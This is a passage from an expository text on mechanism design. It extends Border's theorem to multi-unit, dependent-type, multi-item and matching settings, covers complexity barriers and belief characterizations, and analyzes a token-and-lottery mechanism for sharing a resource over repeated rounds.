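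When types are continuous, the optimal rule divides them into intervals of three kinds. In some, awarding the item to the better applicant creates no incentive to exaggerate. In others, the planner makes the winning probability rise slowly enough to discourage exaggeration. In the rest, she lets the better applicant win and accepts that applicants waste effort on exaggerating. As in the grant example, a rule that leads a type to exaggerate only a little is never optimal.

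The pattern persists in large populations. When many applicants compete for a single item, the optimal rule comes to resemble a contest in which the applicant with the best evidence wins. Yet a pure contest remains worse than the optimal rule, however many applicants there are, because those near the top put great effort into outdoing one another. Some randomness among these applicants avoids most of that effort, and because they are almost equally deserving, it sacrifices little merit. When the number of items grows with the number of applicants, as with college places or public housing, the planner randomizes around the cutoff for receiving one. This helps applicants in the middle and those slightly above them, who no longer need to exaggerate as much to stay ahead.

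## More units, dependent types and settings without a simple test

Border's original theorem covers a single item and bidders with independent types, but governments often sell many spectrum licenses at once, and housing authorities have more than one home to give out. The theorem extends to several identical units and to dependent types with small changes to its inequalities. There is often no comparable test for bidders who want different items or for groups that must share one decision.

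### Several identical units

With several identical units, let $y_i(t_i)$ be the expected number of units that bidder $i$ receives when her type is $t_i$. If any bidder may receive all the units, we only have to multiply the right side of Border's condition by the number of units. This change is not enough when there are limits on how many units a bidder may receive.

Che and colleagues give an example with two bidders and three units. Suppose each bidder is high with probability 0.8. For the set of both high types, the multiplied condition is

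$$2 \cdot 0.8 \cdot y(\text{high}) \;\le\; 3\,(1 - 0.2^2) = 2.88,$$

which allows a high bidder 1.8 units on average. Now suppose that no bidder can use more than two units. A high bidder gets at most 2 when her rival is low. When both are high they share three units, or 1.5 each if the seller treats them alike. Her average is therefore at most $0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1.5 = 1.6$. Checking that nobody expects more than two units would not reveal the problem, because 1.8 is less than 2.

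The multiplied condition wrongly counts all three units as available to high types whenever at least one bidder is high, but a single high bidder can take only two. Both bidders are high with probability 0.64 and exactly one is high with probability 0.32, so the correct limit is $3 \cdot 0.64 + 2 \cdot 0.32 = 2.56$ instead of 2.88. Dividing by the expected number of high bidders, 1.6, gives at most 1.6 units for each high type.

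The general condition makes the same correction. Let $C(G)$ be the most units that a group $G$ of bidders may receive between them, and $L(G)$ the fewest they must receive. For a set $S$ of bidder-types and a combination of types $t$, let $S(t)$ be the group of bidders whose types in $t$ belong to $S$. Che and colleagues proved that an interim rule is feasible if and only if

$$\sum_t f(t)\,L(S(t)) \;\le\; \sum_{(i,t_i)\in S} f_i(t_i)\,y_i(t_i) \;\le\; \sum_t f(t)\,C(S(t)) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

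For a single item, $C$ is 1 for every non-empty group and $L$ is always 0, so the right side is the probability that someone in $S$ is present, as in Border's theorem. Valenzuela-Stookey showed that the upper limits can also vary with the combination of types, for instance if the seller has more units when demand is high.

### Caps and guarantees in the network

In the network for one item, the edges from a combination to its bidder-types needed no capacity limits. A cap of two units per bidder limits each of these edges to $2f(t)$. To cap the total for a group of bidders, Che and colleagues add nodes in their 2011 draft. Suppose the government has seven licenses for two incumbent firms and one entrant. No firm may have more than three, and the incumbents may have at most five between them. Up to $7f(t)$ can flow into each combination $t$. From there, up to $5f(t)$ can go to a new node for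 the incumbents, which passes on at most $3f(t)$ to each incumbent's type. The entrant's type can receive up to $3f(t)$ directly from the combination.

A guarantee puts a minimum on the flow along an edge. If the entrant must get at least one license, at least $f(t)$ must flow from each type combination $t$ to the entrant's type. To handle these minimums, the published version connects the end of the network back to its beginning, so that the flow circulates. A circulation that respects all the limits exists exactly when, for every set of nodes, the minimum flow into the set is no greater than the maximum flow out of it. The upper and lower inequalities of the general condition both follow from this test.

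Guaranteeing units to one group differs from capping everyone else. If large firms may buy at most two of three licenses, the third may stay unsold when the small firms have low valuations. If the seller guarantees the small firms a license, one of them must get it even then. With two small firms, each independently high or low with equal probability, both are low a quarter of the time, so if the rule treats them alike, the lower inequality for their low types requires $y(\text{low}) \ge \tfrac14$.

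When business partners split up and one of them must take over the firm, the cap and the guarantee for the whole group both equal 1. The condition is then Border's usual condition plus the requirement that the winning probabilities add up to 1 on average.

The caps and guarantees have to fit together. They always do if some allocation satisfies all the limits and any two groups with limits are either separate or one inside the other, as with firms inside the group of incumbents. In general, the caps must have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a bidder to a larger group may not raise the cap by more than adding her to a smaller one. Caps on overlapping groups can violate this, as in the earlier example of an infeasible rule that passes every zero-one test. That example has three bidders, each high or low with equal probability, and caps of 3 units per bidder, 4 per pair and 6 overall.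 The rule gives high types 2.25 units and low types 1.625.

### Dependent types

Bidders for an oil field may all have studied the same geological survey, so a high type for one makes high types for the others more likely. The network proof doesn't require independent types, so with finitely many types the feasibility test still works if we replace the product formula in Border's condition with the actual probability that at least one bidder has a type in the set.

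The shortcuts that reduce the number of inequalities can fail, however. Che and colleagues give an example with these probabilities for the four combinations of types:

| | Bidder 2 low | Bidder 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 low | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bidder 1 high | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bidder 1 is supposed to win with probability 0.27 whatever her type, and bidder 2 for certain if she is high and with probability 0.1 if she is low. This rule is infeasible, even though it passes the test for every combination of cutoff sets, which contain each bidder's types most likely to win. When bidder 1 is low, bidder 2 is high five times out of six and then always wins, so bidder 1 can win at most a sixth of the time. The violation shows up in the set containing bidder 1's low type and bidder 2's high type. These types are supposed to win with total probability $0.6 \cdot 0.27 + 0.7 = 0.862$, but at least one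 of them is present only 80% of the time.

With independent types, the threshold for adding a type to the set was the same for all of a bidder's types. Here, the probability that bidder 2 is outside the set is 1/6 if bidder 1's type is low and 1/2 if it is high. The most demanding set can therefore include bidder 1's low type but not her high type, even though both types win equally often.

Independence matters more for incentives, because without it the interim rule no longer determines what a bidder gains by lying. Suppose two bidders are each equally likely to have a high or low type, and their types match 80% of the time. Consider two award rules that treat the bidders alike.

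| Bidder's type | Rival's type | Chance of winning, rule A | Chance of winning, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| high | low | 0.5 | 1 |
| low | high | 0.5 | 0 |
| low | low | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Under both rules, a truthful high bidder wins with probability 0.5 and a truthful low bidder with probability 0.4. A high bidder who reports low still faces a high rival 80% of the time, so she wins with probability $0.8 \cdot 0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 0.375 = 0.475$ under rule A and $0.8 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.1$ under rule B. With independent types, she would win with probability 0.4 under any rule with the same interim probabilities.

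A designer would therefore need a winning probability for every pair of true and reported types. With ten bidders and five types each, that means 250 probabilities instead of 50. Border's inequalities restrict only the 50 for truthful reports.

### Different items

Feasibility is easy to test in an auction of several different items if bidders are additive, meaning that a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items in it. Cai and his co-authors observed in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* that a multi-item interim rule for such bidders is feasible exactly when the rule for each item is feasible on its own. If each one is, the seller can run the items' award rules side by side on the same reports, since nothing prevents a bidder from winning several items. For three items and ten bidders with five types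 each, 150 inequalities are enough.

Even so, the optimal auction may not treat the items separately. A type now lists a bidder's values for all the items, and her chance of winning a painting may depend on how much she wants a vase. The incentive constraints connect the items, but they are linear in the interim probabilities and payments, so a computer can find the optimal auction in time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types. The bidders' types must be independent of one another, but one bidder's values for different items may be related in any way.

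Items can't be treated separately when bidders can use only some combinations of them. *A Conic Approach to the Implementation of Reduced-Form Allocation Rules* (Lang and Yang, 2019) studies problems in which one outcome can affect several participants. The simplest example is a trade between a seller and a buyer, which happens either for both or for neither.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation are each high or low with equal probability. A low-cost seller is supposed to trade for certain and a high-cost seller never. A high-value buyer is supposed to trade for certain and a low-value buyer never. Seller and buyer would both trade half the time overall, but the rule is impossible, because a quarter of the time a low-cost seller meets a low-value buyer. Inequalities that only add up trading probabilities cannot detect this, since here they require nothing more than that no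 probability exceed 1. We have to subtract:

$$\Pr[\text{trade, low-cost seller}] - \Pr[\text{trade, low-value buyer}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{low-cost seller, high-value buyer}].$$

Every trade by a low-cost seller is with either a low-value or a high-value buyer, so subtracting all trades by low-value buyers leaves at most the trades between low-cost sellers and high-value buyers. In the example, the left side is $\tfrac12 - 0$ and the right side is $\tfrac14$.

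Border's inequalities give every bidder-type a coefficient of 0 or 1. Lang and Yang also allow $-1$, and they interpret $+1$ as competition and $-1$ as cooperation. Their inequalities are necessary in all the problems they consider and sufficient in several, including single-item auctions and bilateral trade. They also consider a seller with two identical goods and two buyers who may value the goods more as a pair. The seller can sell both goods to one buyer or split them, and a split resembles a trade because both buyers take part. Testing each good separately doesn't work, and even a list combining all the inequalities for auctions and trades would be incomplete.

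### When the greedy method fails

In many matching problems, such as assigning students to schools, each participant can receive only one item. Valenzuela-Stookey traces the difficulty of these problems to the failure of the greedy method, which serves the highest weight first. For a single item, that method made the best attainable score easy to compute. Suppose schools A and B have one place each. Assigning Ann to A is worth 10 points, Ann to B is worth 9, Bob to A is worth 9, and Bob to B is worth nothing. The greedy method assigns Ann to A and scores 10. The best assignment sends Ann to B and Bob to A and scores 18.

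Returns are not diminishing here. If the only option is sending Ann to A, we can fill one place. Adding the option of sending Bob to A doesn't help, because A has only one place. But if Ann can also go to B, adding Bob's option raises the number of filled places from one to two.

The greedy method still scores at least half the maximum. Each assignment it makes rules out at most two assignments in the best solution, one with the same student and one with the same school, and neither is worth more than the assignment it made. Valenzuela-Stookey uses this bound to derive an approximate version of Border's theorem. Every feasible interim rule satisfies his conditions, and any rule that satisfies them becomes feasible if we halve all its probabilities.

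A related result concerns deferred acceptance, in which students apply to schools in order of preference and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants. For certain objectives, a school district that chooses the priorities well can achieve at least half of what it could if it knew every student's type.

Exact results for matching exist only in special cases. Valenzuela-Stookey cites a 2022 characterization by Lang and co-authors that applies when each participant has at most two possible types. This limit is very restrictive if a type has to describe a participant's values for several items.

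### What counts as a Border-like theorem

Gopalan and colleagues found a reason why exact theorems are so rare. They first had to define such a theorem, because some list of linear inequalities always describes the feasible set when types are finite. They require that the interim rules satisfying the list be exactly the feasible ones, that a fast algorithm can recognize whether a given inequality is on the list, and that each inequality be short enough to write down and check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description.

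This definition allows the list to be exponentially long, as Border's is, and does not require a fast way to find a violated inequality. It only requires that someone who has found one can convince others quickly.

Their main example is a public project, in which a town decides whether to build a bridge that all residents can use. Resident $i$ values it at either 0 or a known amount $a_i$, with equal probability, and only she knows which. An interim rule specifies the probability of construction given each resident's type. Suppose there are two residents and the town builds the bridge half the time overall. The probability of construction given that a resident wants the bridge can then be 0.7 for both residents, but not 0.8. With many residents, it becomes hard to check whether such a list of probabilities is achievable.

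The optimal mechanism is nevertheless simple. A resident who wants the bridge pays at most $a_i$ times the amount by which her report raises the chance of construction. Building the bridge when she reports $a_i$ therefore adds $a_i$ to her virtual value, and building it when she reports 0 subtracts $a_i$. Myerson's theory tells the town to build whenever the sum of these virtual values is positive. Expected revenue is

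$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pm a_1 \pm a_2 \pm \dots \pm a_n\bigr|,$$

where each sign is an independent fair coin toss. The factor of one half appears because positive and negative totals are equally likely and only positive ones bring in revenue.

This number can be used to count the sign patterns in which the values cancel. Suppose three residents have possible values of 2, 4 and 6. The absolute total averages 6 over the eight sign patterns, so revenue is half that, or 3. In two of the patterns the total is zero, because $2 + 4 = 6$. Now add a fourth resident with a possible value of 1. When the other three values don't cancel, adding hers leaves the average absolute total unchanged. When they do cancel, the absolute total rises from 0 to 1, which raises revenue by $\tfrac12$. Total revenue therefore increases by $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12$, to 3.125. If we knew only the two revenues,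 we could double their difference to find that the original values cancel in a quarter of the patterns.

This also works for any list of positive even numbers. Computing optimal revenue exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. This counting problem is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when each proposed solution is easy to check. An algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in the class.

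### The complexity assumption

A Border-like theorem for public projects would make this counting problem too easy. One violated inequality would prove that an interim rule is infeasible, and a computer could check the proof quickly. An NP oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers any yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, could therefore decide whether a given interim rule is infeasible. The ellipsoid method would then find the optimal revenue after a polynomial number of such questions, and we could get the count from the revenue.

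Every problem in #P would then be solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. In the notation of complexity theory, $\#\mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$. The impossibility result assumes that this is false:

$$\#\mathsf{P} \not\subseteq \mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}.$$

Complexity theorists widely believe this. If it were false, a theorem of Seinosuke Toda would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly powerful classes built on NP, collapses to $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$, one of its lowest levels. Roughgarden states the result under the assumption that #P is not contained in any part of the hierarchy, which is more than the proof needs.

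This conflict does not arise for single-item auctions, because their optimal revenue is easy to compute. Ignoring ties, a type's winning probability is the product of each other bidder's probability of having a lower virtual value. The public project depends on whether a sum of many independent terms is positive, and no similar product gives the probability that it is.

Gopalan and colleagues obtained the same result for three other settings. In one, each bidder wants a particular pair of items. In another, each bidder wants at most one of several different items, which confirms that Valenzuela-Stookey had to use an approximation. In the last, bidders correspond to links in a network, and a group can win together if its links form no closed loop.

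The case of the links shows that an exact characterization is not always useful. Alaei and colleagues had already found inequalities that describe the feasible set exactly. Each inequality concerns a set of types, and its right side is again the average, over all combinations of types, of the most that bidders with types in that set can receive. But computing these averages would also give the probability that two points stay connected when each link fails with probability 1/2, which is another #P-hard problem. The limits that Che and colleagues studied in multi-unit auctions can cause the same difficulty, although the right sides are easy to compute in simple cases such as separate caps for each bidder.

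The barrier also rules out replacing the long list with a compact program like the token-passing one, but it still allows approximation. In a wide range of settings, and for any fixed margin of error, Cai and colleagues can compute in polynomial time a mechanism whose revenue is within that margin of the optimum and in which nobody gains more than that margin by lying.

### Beliefs instead of winning probabilities

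Border's inequalities also answer a question about information: which beliefs can several people hold at the same time if they started from the same probabilities? Lang (2023), in *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*, considers a game of chance with exactly one winner. Each player sees her own cards and forms a belief $x_i$, the probability that she will win. Lang proved that a joint distribution of beliefs can arise from some game if and only if the players' average beliefs sum to one and

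$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in C_i\}\bigr] \;\le\; \Pr\bigl[x_i \in C_i \text{ for at least one } i\bigr]$$

for every choice of sets $C_1, \dots, C_n$ of beliefs. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in C_i\}$ is 1 if player $i$'s belief is in $C_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Lang compares the inequality to a betting market. Suppose a bookmaker offers each player a ticket that pays 1 if she wins, at a price equal to her belief, and player $i$ buys only when her belief is in $C_i$. The left side is the bookmaker's expected income. He pays out only if someone has bought a ticket, and at most 1 because there is only one winner. If the inequality failed, he would profit on average from players who all believe the price is fair. For the converse, Lang treats each player's belief as her type and looks for an interim rule in which every type wins with a probability equal to itself. The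 game then exists by Border's theorem for dependent types.

If the players' beliefs that they will win are common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on, they must sum to one. With two players, this is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree, because one player's belief that she will win and the other's belief that she herself will lose are about the same event.

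The two-player case also covers private signals that reveal nothing about each other. Suppose two doctors test a patient who has a disease with probability 1/2, and their results are independent. The disease counts as a win for the first doctor and its absence as a win for the second. As in the efficient high-low auction, each test can then move its doctor's belief that the patient has the disease to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. The patient has the disease if both beliefs are 3/4, is healthy if both are 1/4, and has the disease with probability 1/2 if they differ. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 are impossible for the same reason that two bidders cannot each win 80% of the time when their values are high. If both tests were that accurate, their results would agree too often to be independent.

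The tests can be more informative together than they are separately. For example, each doctor's belief could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the patient having the disease exactly when the two beliefs sum to more than 1. Neither doctor could infer anything about the other's result from their own, but if they shared their beliefs, they would know for certain whether the patient has the disease.

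In persuasion problems, a sender chooses what information to reveal in order to influence others' beliefs. Suppose three candidates are equally likely to get a job, and the employer wants each of them to believe as often as possible that her chance is at least 1/2. If $C_i$ contains all beliefs of at least 1/2, the left side of Lang's inequality is at least half the expected number of persuaded candidates. The right side is at most 1, so the employer can persuade at most two candidates on average. The employer can reach this bound by privately telling the future winner and one randomly chosen loser that they are finalists. Each candidate is then a finalist two-thirds of the time, and each finalist has an even chance of getting the job.

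If the messages must also reveal nothing about each other, the employer can do slightly less. Let $p$ be the probability that each candidate receives an encouraging letter. Lang's inequality requires

$$\tfrac32\,p \;\le\; 1 - (1-p)^3,$$

so $p$ can be at most about 0.634. The employer reaches this limit by sending each letter independently with that probability and hiring at random among the candidates who received one, or among all three if nobody did.

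## An equilibrium for repeated sharing without money

Most of the mechanisms so far use payments to keep reports truthful. Labs that share a telescope usually can't pay each other for it, because they own it jointly. But without payments or some other limit on requests, every lab has a reason to call every night urgent. In *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, David Lin, Siddhartha Banerjee, Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos propose a mechanism for agents who share a resource over many rounds. It limits how often each agent can request the resource and holds a lottery when several request it at once. Border's theorem determines which winning chances such lotteries can deliver.

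### Fair shares and ideal utility

Mingyu Guo, Vincent Conitzer and Daniel Reeves introduced the underlying model in 2009. In each of $T$ rounds, a principal can give one item to one of $n$ agents or leave it unused. In the telescope example, the principal is the administrator and the item is one night at the telescope. At the start of each round, every agent learns only her own value for the item. Her values come from the same distribution in every round, and they are independent across rounds and of the other agents' values. She wants to maximize her total value over the rounds she wins.

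An auctioneer can compare bidders by what they are willing to pay. Without money, nothing shows whether a night matters more to one lab than to another, so the principal can't sensibly aim for the highest total value. Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer therefore proposed in 2021 to measure each agent's success on her own scale. Agent $i$ has a fair share $\alpha_i$, the fraction of rounds meant for her, and the shares sum to one. Her ideal utility is the most she could get per round if she could take the item whenever she liked, but only with probability $\alpha_i$:

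$$v_i^* = \max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i\,\rho(V_i)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho(V_i)\bigr] \le \alpha_i.$$

Here $V_i$ is her value in a round, and $\rho(v)$ is the probability that she takes the item when her value is $v$. She does best by taking it in the fraction $\alpha_i$ of rounds she values most. Suppose a lab has a share of 0.2 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its best fifth of nights has an average value of 0.9, so its ideal utility is $0.2 \cdot 0.9 = 0.18$ per night. A fixed rota that gave the lab every fifth night would yield only 0.1 per night.

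Agents can't all get their ideal utility, because their favorite rounds sometimes coincide. A mechanism's equilibrium factor is the fraction of ideal utility that each agent gets when all follow the equilibrium strategy. Its robustness factor is the fraction that the strategy guarantees an agent whatever the others do, even if they collude against her.

### Equilibria without guarantees, guarantees without equilibria

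Earlier mechanisms achieved one of these goals at a time. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how to obtain equilibria by linking many decisions. If the principal knows that a lab has an urgent need on a fifth of all nights, she can limit it to claiming urgency on a fifth of the nights. The lab then does best by saving its claims for the nights that are urgent. In a separate 2021 paper, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer used repeated all-pay auctions with an artificial currency to reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with money, with a loss that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. These mechanisms require detailed knowledge of the value distributions, which a principal is unlikely to have when she can't compare one agent's values with another's. They also give an agent no guarantee if the others depart from the equilibrium.

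Other mechanisms need no such knowledge and protect each agent whatever the others do. Suppose each agent starts with $\alpha_i T$ credits and no one can win a round for less than two credits. The agents other than $i$ hold fewer than $T$ credits in total, so they can win at most half of the rounds. Agent $i$ can therefore win about half of her favorite rounds, and she has just enough credits to do so. This argument comes from a 2023 paper by Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raises the guarantee from 50% to about 59% by having agents bid random amounts, so that the others can't bid just enough to beat them. But the strategies behind these guarantees do not form an equilibrium, as *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) notes.

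Dynamic max-min fairness was the simplest candidate for combining an equilibrium with a guarantee. In each round, the item goes to the requesting agent with the fewest wins so far relative to her share. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos found in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023) that, under this rule, an agent can again guarantee herself half of her ideal utility by using a threshold strategy, requesting the item whenever her value is above a fixed level.

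*Allocating Public Goods via Dynamic Max-Min Fairness* (Onyeze, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that there may be no equilibrium in threshold strategies, even with two agents who have equal shares and only two possible values. For example, suppose a night is worth 10 to a lab with probability 0.4 and 3 otherwise. If both labs request only the nights worth 10 to them, each wins 32% of all nights and gains 3.2 per night on average. If lab A starts requesting every night, it wins the 60% of nights when lab B makes no request. Those nights are worth 5.8 to lab A on average, so its gain rises to 3.48 per night.

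Lab B can respond by requesting half of all nights, including every valuable one. Since lab A wins the rest, lab B never gets ahead in the count and wins almost all of its requests, for a gain of 4.3. Lab A then does best by requesting only valuable nights again, which gives lab B a reason to request every night. The cycle repeats with the roles reversed, and no pair of fixed thresholds ends it.

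An equilibrium does exist if agents can choose their thresholds at random. But each would have to stick forever to the threshold she drew, even after seeing from the others' requests that a different one would be better. Onyeze and colleagues also propose a strategy for agents with equal shares in which everyone gradually adjusts her request rate to match the past rate of allocation. No agent can then gain by switching to a fixed threshold, because the others would drift towards her request rate and cancel her advantage. This result does not rule out gains from more complicated deviations.

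### Tokens and lotteries

Under dynamic max-min fairness, an agent loses nothing when her request fails, and her requests affect her own and everyone else's later priority. Budgeted Robust Border, the mechanism of Lin and his co-authors, changes both features. Before the first round, each agent receives enough tokens to bid in a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the rounds, plus a small reserve. In each round, she looks at her value and decides whether to bid. Each bid uses one token, whether she wins or loses, and she can't bid once her tokens run out. Leftover tokens are worthless at the end.

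If only one agent bids, that agent gets the item. If several bid, the principal draws the winner from a lottery she fixed in advance for that group of bidders. If no one bids, the item goes unused. Past wins and losses don't affect the lotteries.

The proposed strategy for agent $i$ is to bid whenever her value is in the top fraction $\alpha_i$ of her distribution. For example, a lab with a share of 0.2 bids on the fifth of nights it values most. If several nights tie at the cutoff value, it bids on some of them at random to keep its overall probability of bidding at 0.2. A lab needs to know only its own distribution to do this, and the principal needs to know only the shares.

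### Why bidding in one's best rounds is a best response

Suppose at first that an agent's tokens have to last only on average, so that she may bid in a fraction $\alpha_i$ of rounds in expectation. If all the other agents follow the strategy, each of them bids with probability $\alpha_j$ in every round, independently of everything else. Nothing agent $i$ does changes this. Let $p_i$ be her chance of winning when she bids. It is the same in every round and doesn't depend on her value, so her expected gain per round is

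$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i\,\rho(V_i)\bigr],$$

where $\rho(v)$ is now the probability that she bids when her value is $v$. She can't change $p_i$, so all she can do is choose when to bid, subject to $\mathbb{E}[\rho(V_i)] \le \alpha_i$. This is the problem that defines her ideal utility. Bidding in her best rounds solves it and gives her exactly $p_i v_i^*$. The strategy is therefore a best response for any choice of lotteries, and the lotteries determine only what fraction of her ideal utility she gets.

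This argument requires the agents' values to be independent of one another. If the labs' urgent nights tended to coincide, for instance before a common deadline, a lab would win less often on those nights than on others and might do better to bid at quieter times.

With a fixed stock of exactly $\alpha_i T$ tokens, an agent who follows the strategy would run out early about half the time, because the number of good rounds varies by chance. Lin and his co-authors therefore increase her stock by a fraction

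$$\delta_i = \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln T}{\alpha_i T}}.$$

The probability that she still runs out is then at most of order $1/T^2$, by the Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of independent random variables is to stray far from its average. A lab with a share of 0.2 in 10,000 rounds expects to bid 2,000 times, and this number typically varies by about 40. It receives 332 extra tokens, so it almost never runs out.

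The reserve creates a new incentive to deviate, because a lab can spend it on additional bids, but those bids fall on rounds that the lab values less than the ones it already bids on. Increasing its tokens by a fraction $\delta_i$ therefore increases its utility by at most the same fraction. Even with the small chance that some lab runs out of tokens, a lab's gain from deviating is at most of order $\sqrt{\log T / T}$ per round. The strategies thus form an approximate equilibrium, which becomes exact in the limit as the number of rounds grows.

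The approximation is rough when there are few rounds. In the example with 10,000 rounds, the extra tokens are 16.6% of the basic stock, and a lab whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 could gain about 14% by using them all. With a million rounds, the extra tokens fall to 2% of the basic stock. Ten thousand rounds take 27 years if the labs share a telescope by the night, but little more than a year if they share a computer cluster by the hour.

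The mechanism can also have an exact equilibrium if it continues forever, agents care only about their long-run average, and the principal enforces the bid limit in every round. By each round $t$, an agent may have bid at most $\alpha_i t$ times plus a reserve calculated for $t$ rounds. The reserve shrinks to zero as a fraction of $t$, so in the long run no one can bid in more than her share of the rounds.

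### Choosing the lotteries for two agents

Suppose a small lab has a share of 0.2 and a large one has a share of 0.8. In 1,000 nights, the small lab bids about 200 times and the large one about 800 times. Both bid on about 160 nights. If a fair coin toss decided those nights, each lab would win about 80 of them. The small lab would then win 120 of its 200 bids, or 60%, and the large lab would win 720 of its 800, or 90%. The large lab does better because most of its bids face no competition.

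To equalize the two fractions, the small lab has to win 80% of the clashes.

| | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 200 | 800 |
| Wins without competition | 40 | 640 |
| Wins in clashes | 128 | 32 |
| Total wins | 168 | 672 |
| Fraction of bids won | 84% | 84% |

In general, if the shares are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the agent with share $\alpha$ wins a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the clashes, and each agent wins a fraction $1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)$ of its bids.

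### Bidding as a type with two values

With more agents, the principal needs a lottery for every group that might bid together. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and all their lotteries jointly determine how often each agent wins. Using Border's theorem, we can check which winning probabilities are possible without having to construct the lotteries. To apply it, we treat each agent as a bidder with two types, "bidding" with probability $\alpha_i$ and "not bidding" otherwise. Agent $i$ should win with probability $p_i$ when she bids and never when she doesn't. The lotteries are then an ex post allocation rule, and the numbers $p_i$ form its interim rule.

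Border's condition for a group $I$ of agents becomes

$$\sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\,p_i \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{i \in I} (1-\alpha_i).$$

The left side is the probability that someone in the group wins, and the right side is the probability that someone in it bids. For the group of all agents the two sides must be equal, because the item never goes unused when someone bids. If every agent is to win the same fraction $p$ of her bids, the left side for this group is $p$, since the shares sum to one. The only possible value is therefore

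$$p = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1-\alpha_j).$$

It remains to check the smaller groups. Let $s$ be a group's total share and $P$ the probability that none of its members bids. Border's condition for the group is then $s\,p \le 1-P$, which limits $p$ to

$$p \;\le\; \frac{1-P}{s}.$$

This holds with equality for the group of all agents, so it holds for every group if the right side never rises when another agent joins. Adding an agent $k$ raises the numerator by $\alpha_k P$, the probability that she bids and no one already in the group does, and raises the denominator by $\alpha_k$. The ratio therefore doesn't rise as long as $P \le (1-P)/s$, or equivalently $P(1+s) \le 1$. This is always true, because $1 - x \le e^{-x}$ implies $P \le e^{-s}$, and $1+s \le e^s$.

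All of Border's inequalities hold, so suitable lotteries exist for any list of fair shares. The same bound on $P$, applied to all agents together, shows that the chance that no one bids is at most $1/e$, so every agent wins at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of her bids.

When all shares are equal, the principal can choose a winner at random from those who bid. With unequal shares, this favors agents with larger shares. For example, three agents with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would win 77%, 68% and 65% of their bids in an equal lottery. The common fraction is $1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.72$, and the following lotteries achieve it.

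| Who bids | Probability | Agent 1's chance | Agent 2's chance | Agent 3's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.28 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 only | 0.12 | – | 1 | – |
| 3 only | 0.07 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 0.07 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.03 | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Agent 1, for instance, wins with probability $0.28 + 0.036 + 0.035 + 0.009 = 0.36$, which is 72% of the 0.5 probability that she bids. Other lotteries also give all three agents 72%. These lotteries are all equally good in equilibrium, but some protect an agent much better than others if the other agents collude against her.

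### A second proof from max-min fairness

*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* also contains a new proof of this two-type case of Border's theorem. The proof obtains the lotteries by simulating dynamic max-min fairness, the rule that has no equilibrium in threshold strategies.

In the simulation, each agent requests the item at random in a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the rounds. An agent who falls behind in wins relative to her share gets top priority. This keeps all the agents' wins in proportion to their shares unless some group requests so rarely that it would fall behind even if it won every round in which a member made a request. Border's condition rules out such a group, so in the long run all agents win the same fraction of their requests. Since someone gets the item whenever there is a request, this fraction is again $1 - \prod_j(1-\alpha_j)$.

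We use the simulation to set the lottery for each group. Each member's chance of winning is the fraction of all rounds in which they would have won if exactly that group had made a request, including rounds in which a different group actually did. Replacing the moving line with these fixed chances doesn't change how often agents win on average, because the order of the line depends only on earlier rounds and is independent of who makes a request in the current one. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the small lab is at the front of the line 80% of the time, which matches its chance of winning a clash.

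The same method works for unequal winning fractions if we set each agent's share in the simulation in proportion to how often that agent should win. If Border's condition also holds with equality for some smaller group, the proof approximates the rule by rules for which the inequality is strict for every smaller group.

The principal can run the simulation before the first real round. Once she has fixed the lotteries, agents can no longer raise their own priority by waiting or lower others' priority by letting them win.

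### No mechanism can guarantee more

The equilibrium factor $1 - \prod_j(1-\alpha_j)$ is the highest that any mechanism can guarantee for all value distributions. To see why, suppose that in each round the item is worth 1 to agent $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and nothing otherwise. Her ideal utility is then $\alpha_i$, since she could take the item every time she wants it. If a mechanism gives every agent at least a fraction $\lambda$ of her ideal utility, their utilities add up to at least

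$$\lambda \sum_i \alpha_i = \lambda$$

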